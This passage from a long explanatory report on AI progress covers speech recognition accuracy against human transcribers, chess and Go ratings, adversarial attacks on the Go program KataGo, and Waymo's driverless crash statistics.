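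The 18.5% was not a record. The record holders processed the speech several times and adapted to each speaker, which neither program in the comparison did. The best published rate therefore fell more gradually than the switch of method suggests. By 2015 several groups had reached 12–14% on the year-2000 test calls with much simpler systems than the 2004 winner, and IBM had cut its rate from 10.4% to 8.0%.

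Saon and colleagues then forecast that programs would reach human accuracy within a decade, probably with several orders of magnitude more training data. Microsoft claimed to have reached it 17 months later. For *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) trained their acoustic models on about 2,000 hours of speech, almost the same amount as IBM. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum had been further off. He wrote on Language Log that in the 1980s he had expected the task to take forty or fifty years, and that he would have bet against seeing it done.

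Better models produced most of Microsoft's gain. One of the team's best single networks had an error rate of 8.6% with a language model based on counts of short word sequences. Neural language models cut this to 6.6%, and combining many different networks cut it to 5.8%. Data mattered less on this test, where increasing the training speech from 300 hours to 2,000 cut the same network's error rate from 7.7% to 6.6%. The extra speech helped more on CallHome, where it cut the error rate from 17.0% to 12.5%.

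### Did machines match people?

Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4%, but the figure came from a personal communication without supporting data. Microsoft and IBM therefore each measured human error rates on calls from the 2000 test set.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's program | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's program, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
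| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |

Microsoft included the calls in the weekly batch of recordings that it sends to a commercial transcription company, without telling the transcribers. One person wrote each transcript and a second corrected it. They heard short clips of one side of the call, as the program did. The result is a fair measure of ordinary professional work. The program's lead of 0.1 points on Switchboard amounts to about 20 words. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) reports that this lead was not statistically significant.

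IBM set out to measure how accurately people transcribe conversation. Its supplier picked three transcribers with good records and taught them the conventions of the answer key, and a fourth, senior transcriber checked their work. The first pass alone took 12 to 14 times as long as the recordings. All three made fewer errors than Microsoft's program on Switchboard, and on CallHome even the least accurate made about a quarter fewer than IBM's own program. Saon and colleagues concluded that matching human accuracy was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome.

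The large gap between the two human results on CallHome probably comes from how much context the transcribers had. Stolcke and Droppo learned from the IBM team that its transcribers could hear the entire conversation, which helps with unfamiliar names and ways of speaking. IBM's best transcriber also left out far fewer words than Microsoft's. Programs at the time handled each utterance separately, so a test on isolated clips favors them by removing context that people normally use.

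Microsoft's program was therefore about as accurate as ordinary professionals. A year later Microsoft reported about 12% fewer errors, which implies an error rate of roughly 5.1% on Switchboard, the same as IBM's best human transcriber.

Microsoft's program and its transcribers also made similar mistakes. Speakers who were hard for one tended to be hard for the other, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. Both mostly made errors on short words such as "I", "it" and "and". The main exception was that the program more often wrote "uh-huh" (which tells the other person to go on) when the speaker had said "uh" (which signals that the speaker wants to go on). It did this 29 times on Switchboard, compared with 4 times for the transcribers.

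At a speech conference, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors a correct transcript beside a human and a machine version, and asked which version a human had made. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials (53%), which could easily be chance. They saw only text, and only utterances that the human and the machine had transcribed differently. The result counts against the common belief that machine errors are bizarre while human errors preserve the meaning, at least for this program and these calls.

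*Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) argues from experience that human transcribers tend to make fewer and less drastic errors of meaning than machines. It also objects that the record systems were too slow to use. Some of the systems' networks could not start until the speaker had finished, and combining many networks multiplied the computation for a small gain in accuracy. Microsoft's individual systems had error rates of 6.4% to 7.7%.

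### A flawed answer key

IBM later brought the Switchboard record down to 4.3%. Its researchers acknowledged that most of the test speakers also appear in the training data, that they had tuned their settings on the test set, and that earlier studies might have overestimated the human error rate, as quoted in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022).

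Of the 40 test speakers, 36 also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight other conversations. Saon and colleagues thought this a serious problem because networks are very good at memorising how a particular person talks. Stolcke and Droppo found little sign of such memorisation in Microsoft's program. Its error rate was 5.9% on familiar speakers and 7.5% on the four new ones, but the human transcribers, who had never heard any of them, had rates of 6.0% and 7.7%, so the new speakers were apparently just harder to understand. Four speakers are too few to settle the question, and the comparison doesn't address the tuning, which could have lowered the 4.3% figure by an unknown amount.

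Faria and colleagues then had a linguist correct the answer key with the help of transcripts from four commercial services. Most of the changes concerned contractions. A script had expanded every "I'm" in the key to "I am", so a single mistake could count twice. The researchers also relaxed some scoring rules. For example, they no longer penalised a program for leaving out "uh-huh".

| | Original key and rules | Corrected key and new rules |
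|---|---|---|
| IBM's research program | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Microsoft's commercial service | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Amazon's commercial service | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| Google's commercial service | 11.1% | 6.4% |

About half of the first two programs' measured errors disappeared. For IBM's program, corrections to the key account for roughly 70% of the fall, and changes to the scoring account for the rest. On ImageNet, by contrast, correcting the labels hardly changed the best networks' error rate.

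This also casts doubt on the idea that no program could do much better than a 4% error rate. That limit seemed plausible because even very careful transcribers had disagreed with each other on 4.1–4.5% of the words in similar calls. Part of that disagreement was probably about how to write things down rather than what people had said, and clearer conventions can remove that part without anyone hearing better.

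On the corrected key, the two best human services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, about twice that of IBM's program. But the program received recordings already cut into utterances, and it had been trained on speech from most of the speakers. Nobody has rescored the work of IBM's careful 2017 transcribers on the corrected key, so the comparison shows only that the program beat commercial human services on these calls.

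Microsoft's commercial service, which had to handle whole recordings, came close to the better human service and cost about 3 cents a minute instead of $2.75. The human services were still more accurate in the words they wrote down, of which 97.2–97.5% were correct, compared with 96.4% for Microsoft's service. The human transcribers' errors were more often omissions, such as leaving out a stutter.

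### Several voices and distant microphones

Each Switchboard speaker is on a separate line, so the voices never mix. A program that assumes one speaker per line can fail when a second person talks on it. Microsoft's program made this assumption, and on CallHome its error rates were 37.5% and 64.7% for two people who occasionally joined in on someone else's side of the call.

The CHiME challenges are contests in recognising noisy and distant speech. In 2018 and 2020 they used recordings of dinner parties in real homes, where microphones around the rooms picked up four friends talking over each other as they cooked and ate. The best entry got about 46% of words wrong in 2018 and about 31% in 2020, even though the organisers supplied the times at which each person spoke. By then the lowest error rate on Switchboard was around 5%. At the pace between the two contests, the CHiME error rate would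 halve about every three and a half years, but the 2020 task was easier because the organisers had synchronised the microphones better.

People cope much better than programs with the echoes and other voices that a distant microphone picks up. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* describes a comparison in which the gap between human transcribers and a Baidu program grew sharply as background noise increased. Part of the reason was that most of the training data was clear American speech.

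### Unequal error rates

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched nearly 20 hours of recordings by the speakers' age and sex. On average the programs got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five showed a substantial gap.

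Differences in vocabulary or grammar could have caused this gap, because the language models might have been trained on little African American English. The researchers compared identical phrases that speakers from both groups had used. The gap was just as large, which suggests that the problem lay in the acoustic models and a shortage of Black voices in the training data. Even the 19% error rate for white speakers is more than three times Microsoft's 2016 rate on Switchboard, so a good score on one set of conversations did not carry over to another.

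Accents produce similar gaps, but they also make the human baseline less reliable. In the comparison with Baidu's program, the human transcribers did worse on non-American accents too, probably because most of them were American. A program can seem to match people on Indian English, for example, if the people tested rarely hear it. Transcribers from the speaker's own region would probably make far fewer errors.

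More data is only a partial remedy. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* estimated that a good program for American English alone needed more than 5,000 hours of transcribed speech. Collecting that much for every accent and dialect would be impractical.

### Invented sentences

Some newer programs occasionally write whole sentences that nobody said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they described violence that the speaker never mentioned.

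Whisper invented text more often when a larger share of the recording contained no speech. This is probably because it chooses each word based partly on the words it has already written, so it can continue with plausible text when the sound provides little information. The older type of program also had a language model, but its acoustic model had to match every word to a stretch of sound.

Such failures barely raise the word error rate. Suppose 1,000 clips contain 20 words each, and the program adds an invented ten-word sentence to ten of them. Those 100 insertions in 20,000 words raise the error rate by half a percentage point. Misspelling 100 fillers would raise it by the same amount, though a hospital would much prefer that to ten invented sentences about a patient.

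### Programs in 2026

Researchers now compare programs on collections of varied recordings. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers 86 automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems from 26 organisations, with results up to 27 March 2026. Its short English clips come from meetings, company earnings calls, audiobooks, podcasts, talks and the European Parliament. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record results, describes the leaderboard as a response to the saturation of tests on short English clips.

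| Test | Best average error | Best system | Whisper Large v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short English clips | 5.4% | Cohere Labs Transcribe | 7.4% |
| Longer English recordings | 7.3% | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 11.2% |
| Five other European languages | 2.7% | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 4.8% |

On short English clips, the ten best systems all have error rates between 5.4% and 6.1%. If Whisper Large v3, which OpenAI released in November 2023, was about as accurate as the best systems of that time, errors have since fallen at a rate that would halve them in about five years. Other systems may already have been better than Whisper, in which case progress has been slower.

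Performance on short clips is a poor guide to performance on longer recordings. Cohere's program, the leader on short clips, gets 9.7% of words wrong on the longer recordings, and an NVIDIA program's error rate rises from 5.6% on short clips to 11.2%. The two sets also differ in content, since the longer one includes many unscripted interviews. About half of its audio comes from the interview collection that Koenecke and colleagues used for their Black speakers. The published average combines these interviews with earnings calls and talks, so it does not show whether the racial gap has narrowed.

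In the German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese tests, people read text aloud, whereas much of the English speech is spontaneous, so the low error rates for those five languages don't show that programs handle them better than English. All the scores ignore punctuation and filler words. Srivastav and colleagues can't rule out that some programs were trained on the test recordings, but they use several collections so that a suspiciously good result on one stands out.

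The leaderboard has no results for most of the world's languages. One of Meta's programs accepts 1,676 languages, but the tests cover only six, all European. Covering more languages also seems to increase errors in English. When NVIDIA extended one program from English to 25 languages, its error rate on English rose from 6.05% to 6.32%, and the rate for another that went from 4 languages to 25 rose from 6.50% to 7.15%. Meta's program has an error rate of 8.1% on the short English clips, about 1.5 times the leader's rate.

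## Chess and Go

Chess and Go have no answer key for counting a program's errors, so researchers rate programs and people by the results of their games against each other. The ratings place all players, from beginners to the strongest programs, on one scale with no maximum, so it can still measure progress after programs overtake people. Chess programs took roughly fifty years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human players, and Go programs took more than thirty. But Go programs covered the last stretch, from strong amateur play to beating champions, in a few years at most.

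### Elo ratings

The usual scale is the Elo rating. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, a player with a rating lead of d over an opponent should score this share of the points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.316), or 76%. With a 400-point lead, the expected score is 1/1.1, or 91%, so the weaker player gets about one point in eleven. A player's rating rises or falls depending on whether they score more or less than the formula predicts. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) puts an average club player at around 1500 and national-level players above 2000. Only differences in rating matter, so ratings from two separate lists are comparable only if some players link the lists.

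When a program is rated d Elo points above its opponent, its ratio of points lost to points won is 10^(−d/400), which halves with every 120 points of rating. A program that gains 50 points a year against a fixed opponent halves this ratio about every two and a half years. A straight line on a chart of Elo ratings thus shows the same kind of progress as a straight line on a logarithmic chart of error rates.

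In chess, researchers can also measure the size of each mistake. A strong program evaluates the position in pawns twice, once assuming the best move and once after the move actually played. If the best move keeps an advantage of 0.5 pawns and the player's move keeps only 0.2, the player lost 0.3 pawns. The average loss per move uses far more information than the result of the game. Bilalic and Vaci (2024), in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players to study how AI had affected human play. But average loss is a poor measure for the best programs, because the evaluating program can't detect mistakes that it would make itself. It also makes players who choose quiet positions look stronger than they are, because most moves in those positions lose little.

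### Fifty years of chess programs

| Year | Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | About 800 |
| Mid-1960s | MacHack | About 1500 |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 |
| 2011 | Deep Rybka 3 | About 3200 |
| 2020 | Best program in July | 3558 |

The ratings for 1957, 2006 and 2020 come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The 1984 rating comes from *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, and the other two come from *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*. From 1984 onward, the main record is the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware.

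The early ratings are weak evidence. AI Impacts took the figure of 800 from a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec and couldn't find his source, while another chart put a machine above 1000 around 1950. The figure for MacHack looks too high. According to the Internet Chess Club (2025), programs like it could beat at least beginners by 1967, and in its first tournament it had one draw and four losses against an amateur.

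AI Impacts dates the point when chess programs passed the best human players to 2006, when Rybka's rating exceeded Garry Kasparov's 2851, then the highest human rating. Rybka's rating was also above the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, which was still the human record in 2020. By this measure, programs took 49 years to go from beginner level to beyond the best players, compared with three years to go from the level of untrained people to that of trained people on ImageNet. The better-known date is 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½. That would shorten the time to forty years, but six games are too few to show that Deep Blue would have had the higher rating.

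On the Swedish list, the best rating rose by about 58 points a year between 1984 and 2006 and about 47 points a year between 2006 and 2020, so progress slowed only a little after programs passed the human champion. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for jumps in the same list between 1984 and 2018 and found none worth ten years of normal progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years. It came when a much stronger program and faster hardware entered the list together, and the average program then gained 120 points.

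Such a steady climb can still look sudden to anyone who only follows matches against the champion, because the winner changes even though the program's rating rises at the same rate throughout. A program that gains 50 points a year is 200 points behind the champion four years before it draws level, and should score 24% against him. Four years after drawing level, it should score 76%.

### Faster computers or better programs?

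*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used. Ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year, and each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points. More computing power helps a program look further ahead, but the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the number of moves, so steady gains in rating needed exponential growth in computing power.

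Computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. Programmers' methods improved over the same decades as the hardware, and when two causes rise together, a correlation with one also includes much of the effect of the other. The remaining 12% therefore understates the contribution of better programming.

Running old and new programs on the same hardware separates the two causes better. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* did this with versions of Stockfish, a leading program, and attributed 30–50% of the progress to computing power and 50–70% to better algorithms. The test covered only about a decade, and its result may not hold for long games. But Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a finding that a modern program would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer, years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power.

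### Draws between top chess programs

By 2021 the best version of Stockfish had a rating of 3547, according to Thompson and colleagues. The Elo formula predicts that Carlsen, at his peak, would score about 2% of the points against it. Games against people are therefore almost useless for comparing the top programs, so testers have to play the programs against each other.

Most games between top chess programs end in draws if they start from the normal position, which limits how far the better program can lead in rating. Suppose 90% of games are drawn and the better program wins the rest. It scores 55%, which gives it a lead of only 35 rating points. If 98% are drawn, a program that never loses leads by only 7 points. Measured progress can therefore shrink even while programs keep getting better at finding good moves.

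Testers respond by starting games from openings that favour one side. Each pair of programs plays each opening twice, swapping sides. If the stronger program wins with the better side and draws with the worse one, it scores 75%, which corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo points, although the same two programs might have drawn every game from the normal starting position. Testers also play thousands of games to detect small differences.

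The size of a rating gain at this level thus depends partly on the choice of openings. Draws could explain part of the slowdown after 2006, but the ratings alone can't show how much. Draws are rare in Go because the second player usually receives a bonus that includes half a point, which rules out a tied score.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

Go was much harder than chess for programs because it offers so many moves. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go.

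Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first Go program to 1968 and estimates that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. The 1987 date rests on informed guesses because early programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings. In 2006, a new search method, which judges a move by playing out many possible games from it, brought programs to advanced amateur level, but only on a small board.

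AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, combined this kind of search with deep neural networks that suggested moves and judged positions. Its results came quickly:

| Date | Opponent | Result for AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Fan Hui, European champion | Won 5–0 |
| March 2016 | Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players | Won 4–1 |
| May 2017 | Ke Jie, ranked first in the world | Won a three-game match |
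| October 2017 | The version that beat Ke Jie | New version won 89 of 100 games |

Based on the last result, Grace dates superhuman play to 2017, more than thirty years after programs passed beginners. Winning 89% of games corresponds to a rating lead of about 360 points. Even if the May version would have beaten Ke Jie in only 11% of games, the October version should have been his equal. This assumes that a lead over another program carries over to games against people, which is not always true in Go.

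### How far AlphaGo broke the trend

Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs had improved by an average of 84 Elo points a year since the 1970s. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, which implies a lead of nearly 1,100 points, or about 13 years of average progress. Estimates from such lopsided results are rough, but even a 99.5% win rate would imply 11 years, so AlphaGo was about a decade ahead of the trend.

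Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* quotes the president of the British Go Association, who called AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argued that AlphaGo added very little to existing technology and still broke the trend in Go. If he is right, a program's abilities can jump even when the underlying methods improve gradually, and someone watching only the ratings may get no warning.

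The best argument against a true jump is that AlphaGo had far more money and hardware than the programs that set the earlier trend. Brundage thought AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of schedule, but he also thought people should have expected a large new effort to beat a trend set by small teams. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, one event in November 2014 used dual-core laptops. Eleven months later, AlphaGo played Fan Hui with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors.

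Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 246 points in Go. If each of AlphaGo's ordinary processors counts as only one core, AlphaGo had about 600 times as many cores as the laptops. That difference would predict a gain of nearly 700 points, or eight years of average progress, without counting AlphaGo's graphics processors.

But hardware can't explain everything. DeepMind got the 99.8% result with a version that ran on a single machine, so much of that lead probably came from the neural networks. Computing power also explained only 49% of the variation in Go ratings, compared with 88% in chess. Constantin (2017) noted in *Performance Trends in AI* that in DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo, its rating rose only about linearly, or more slowly, as hardware grew exponentially.

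The networks needed a lot of computing power for training as well as for play. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the computing used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, and AlphaGo Zero, the October 2017 version of AlphaGo. The effects of better methods and more computing power are hard to separate because the new method could use the extra power.

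In chess too, a well-funded project was ahead of ordinary programs by most of a decade. Deep Blue, which used 480 specialised processors, beat Kasparov nine years before a program on the Swedish list, running on ordinary hardware, had a higher rating than his. However, a single match is weaker evidence than a rating.

AlphaGo was a real jump above the trend in Go ratings over time, and a forecaster who had extended that trend would have been off by about ten years. The jump is a good deal smaller after adjusting for computing power. But to predict it from computing power, the forecaster would also have had to guess that a large company was about to apply its hardware and deep networks to Go.

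### Superhuman programs that lose

Thompson and colleagues give AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5135, compared with about 3800 for the human champion Shin Jinseo. By the Elo formula, Shin would win about one game in 2,200 against it. But the formula assumes that a program that beats strong players will beat weak ones even more easily, and experiments have shown that this assumption can be badly wrong.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its internal settings. Training the attacking program took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The table shows the attacking program's win rate by the number of positions KataGo examined before each move.

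| Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at the first setting. At the last setting, a move takes over an hour even on high-end home computers. More search helped, but not enough to be a practical defence.

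The attacker lost to human amateurs, but its 97.3% score against KataGo would put it more than 600 points above KataGo on the Elo scale. No set of ratings can represent these results, because KataGo beats professionals, who beat the amateurs who beat the attacker. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of a game that it went on to lose.

A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the attacker's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the same kind of attack against several other leading programs.

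### Attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The original attacker soon lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against a defended version that examined 4,096 positions per move.

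In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training the attacker and training the defender against each other, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a different design that might not share the blind spot. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program.

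| Defence | Positions defender examined per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same version, a different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, a different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

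All three defences failed, although the first two made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round program won only 4% when that program examined 4,096 positions per move. But training the attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent. The vision transformer was also somewhat weaker than KataGo and played at roughly the level of the best human players when it examined 32,768 positions per move. A separate 2024 study by Wu and colleagues found that a hybrid of the two network designs was more resistant to attack but still vulnerable.

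Most of the successful attacks were variants of the original one. People find these variants about equally easy to counter, but a program that had learned to stop one often lost to the next. A comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research, suggests that the relevant positions come up too rarely when a program plays itself for it to get enough practice with them. This fits the earlier example of a learner whose remaining errors all come from rare situations. Such errors hardly affect a program's rating in ordinary play, but an opponent who knows about them can cause them in almost every game.

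Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, since defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. Finding the attacks is harder, and took 18 times as much computing power as the defence in their nine-round experiment. They also suggest training programs against a more varied set of opponents instead of mainly against themselves. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the same approach needs testing on strong programs for other games.

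## Driving without a human driver

Rare situations cause much of the serious harm on the road, though they lose a Go program few games. A driverless car can go thousands of miles without trouble and still be more dangerous than a human driver, so a test set of a few thousand items can't show whether it is safe. Human drivers also set a demanding baseline. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 road deaths per 100 million miles since 2014.

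### How many miles prove safety

Suppose driverless cars have gone m miles without killing anyone. If their true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−rm). That chance falls to 5% when

m = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

Human driving results in about one death per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to travel about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A single death raises the required distance to about 470 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 630 million.

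Measuring more common outcomes takes far fewer miles. The first three human-driver rates below cover city streets and come from the safety page of Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
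| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death (national rate) | 0.01 | 300 million |

Early milestones therefore proved little. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a driver. The 95% interval for such a count runs from 0.2 to 7.2, which includes the national human rate of 3.3 vehicles per million miles. The lack of deaths did not prove much either. Federal crash reports listed no fatal crash of a highly automated car from July 2021 to the end of 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Human drivers would have had about a 60% chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

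By June 2026 Waymo's total was 271.3 million miles. The company says this is still too few for a separate result on deaths.

### From desert races to paid rides

Three DARPA contests started the modern effort to build driverless cars. In 2004 the best car covered just over 7 miles of a 142-mile desert course. A year later five cars finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours. In 2007 six cars completed a course through a mock town, where they had to obey traffic rules and deal with other vehicles.

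The jump from 7 miles to 132 in one year encouraged great optimism. But by the same formula, 132 miles without a failure shows only that the winner probably failed less than once every 44 miles on that kind of road. Human drivers have crashes that injure someone a few times per million miles.

In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have them in commercial service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

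Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but its cars drove only 74,000 miles there without a driver that year, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The forecasts were roughly right about when a first service would open and badly wrong about its size. Teoh and colleagues say that a single crash was enough to shut down each of two other companies' programs: Uber's, after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, after a car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

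Waymo's service then grew quickly. The first and third figures below come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and the others come from Liberal.gr's *Waymo*.

| Date | Rides per week | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | – |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 5 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 5 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months |

eWeek had extended the earlier trend to a million rides a week by early 2026, which was twice the actual number. By 1 September 2026 Waymo served 13 metropolitan areas, according to Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. Growth in California has been slower. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, puts the September figure there at 357,000 rides a week, only 8% above the peak in April. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months in between.

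### Disengagements

For years the only regular public measure of progress was the number of disengagements. A disengagement occurs when a test car's software hands control to the human behind the wheel or that person takes over. California requires companies to report disengagements every year. The table gives the figures for Google's cars, which became Waymo's at the end of 2016.

| Reporting year | Miles per disengagement |
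|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,200 |
| 2016 | 5,100 |
| 2017 | 5,600 |
| 2018 | 11,000 |
| 2019 | 13,000 |
| 2020 | 30,000 |
| 2021 | 8,000 |

Between 2015 and 2020 the rate halved about every 13 months. In 2021 it nearly quadrupled, probably because Waymo was doing far more of its testing on San Francisco's harder streets, not because the cars had become less capable.

A company can lower its takeover rate by testing on easy roads, and it decides for itself which takeovers count as reportable. The rate also depends on the test drivers, because cautious ones take over more often than careless ones. Most takeovers do not prevent a crash, so the rate is a poor measure of injury risk.

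### Waymo's crash record

Crash counts are a better measure if the human figures cover similar driving and similar crashes. Waymo counts its own crashes using federally required reports, regardless of fault. It calculates the human rate from police records and mileage in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

The table covers all 271.3 million miles. The last column gives 95% intervals calculated from the crash counts, treating the human rate as exact.

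| Crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, motorcyclist involved | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

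Chance can't explain differences this large. It is less clear whether Waymo's cars are still improving. The reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% at 170 million miles to 94% at 220 million and then to 95%, but the rise means little because the latest total includes only three such crashes. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% at all three points, and Waymo's study of its first 7.1 million miles had already found 80%. These are running totals, so they change slowly, but more than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, and adding them did not change the injury-crash figure.

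Other drivers are probably a large part of the reason. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, 88 were collisions between the front of one vehicle and the rear of another. The reduction for this type of crash is only 48%, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

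Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar result for driverless cars from all companies. In the more severe rear-end crashes, these cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Even if Waymo eliminated every injury crash except the 88 rear-end ones, its total reduction would rise only from 82% to 91%. Better software could therefore cut the cars' own mistakes much further with little effect on the total reduction.

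### Checks by outsiders

Waymo's staff developed the method and wrote most of the papers behind it, so an outside check is useful even though they published in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. Teoh and colleagues did one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund.

The 1,692 federal reports from 2021 to 2024 described 977 separate incidents. Removing those that happened off public roads, were not real crashes or occurred under manual control left 736. Many of these were trivial, because companies had to report any contact. Three researchers therefore read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

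Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same cities. Allowing for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The IIHS study *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) put the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

The two studies agree less well on individual cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures count different things, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain IIHS's 35%. If drivers or police there leave many minor crashes unrecorded, human drivers look safer than they are.

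IIHS took the mileage and crash accounts from Waymo, so its check was not fully independent. Jang had a language model apply similar rules to similar accounts. The report form named a police agency in 512 cases, but the model judged 240 of them not worth a police report, almost always because the written account never mentioned the police. Human readers could make the same mistake, which would make Waymo's record look better than it is.

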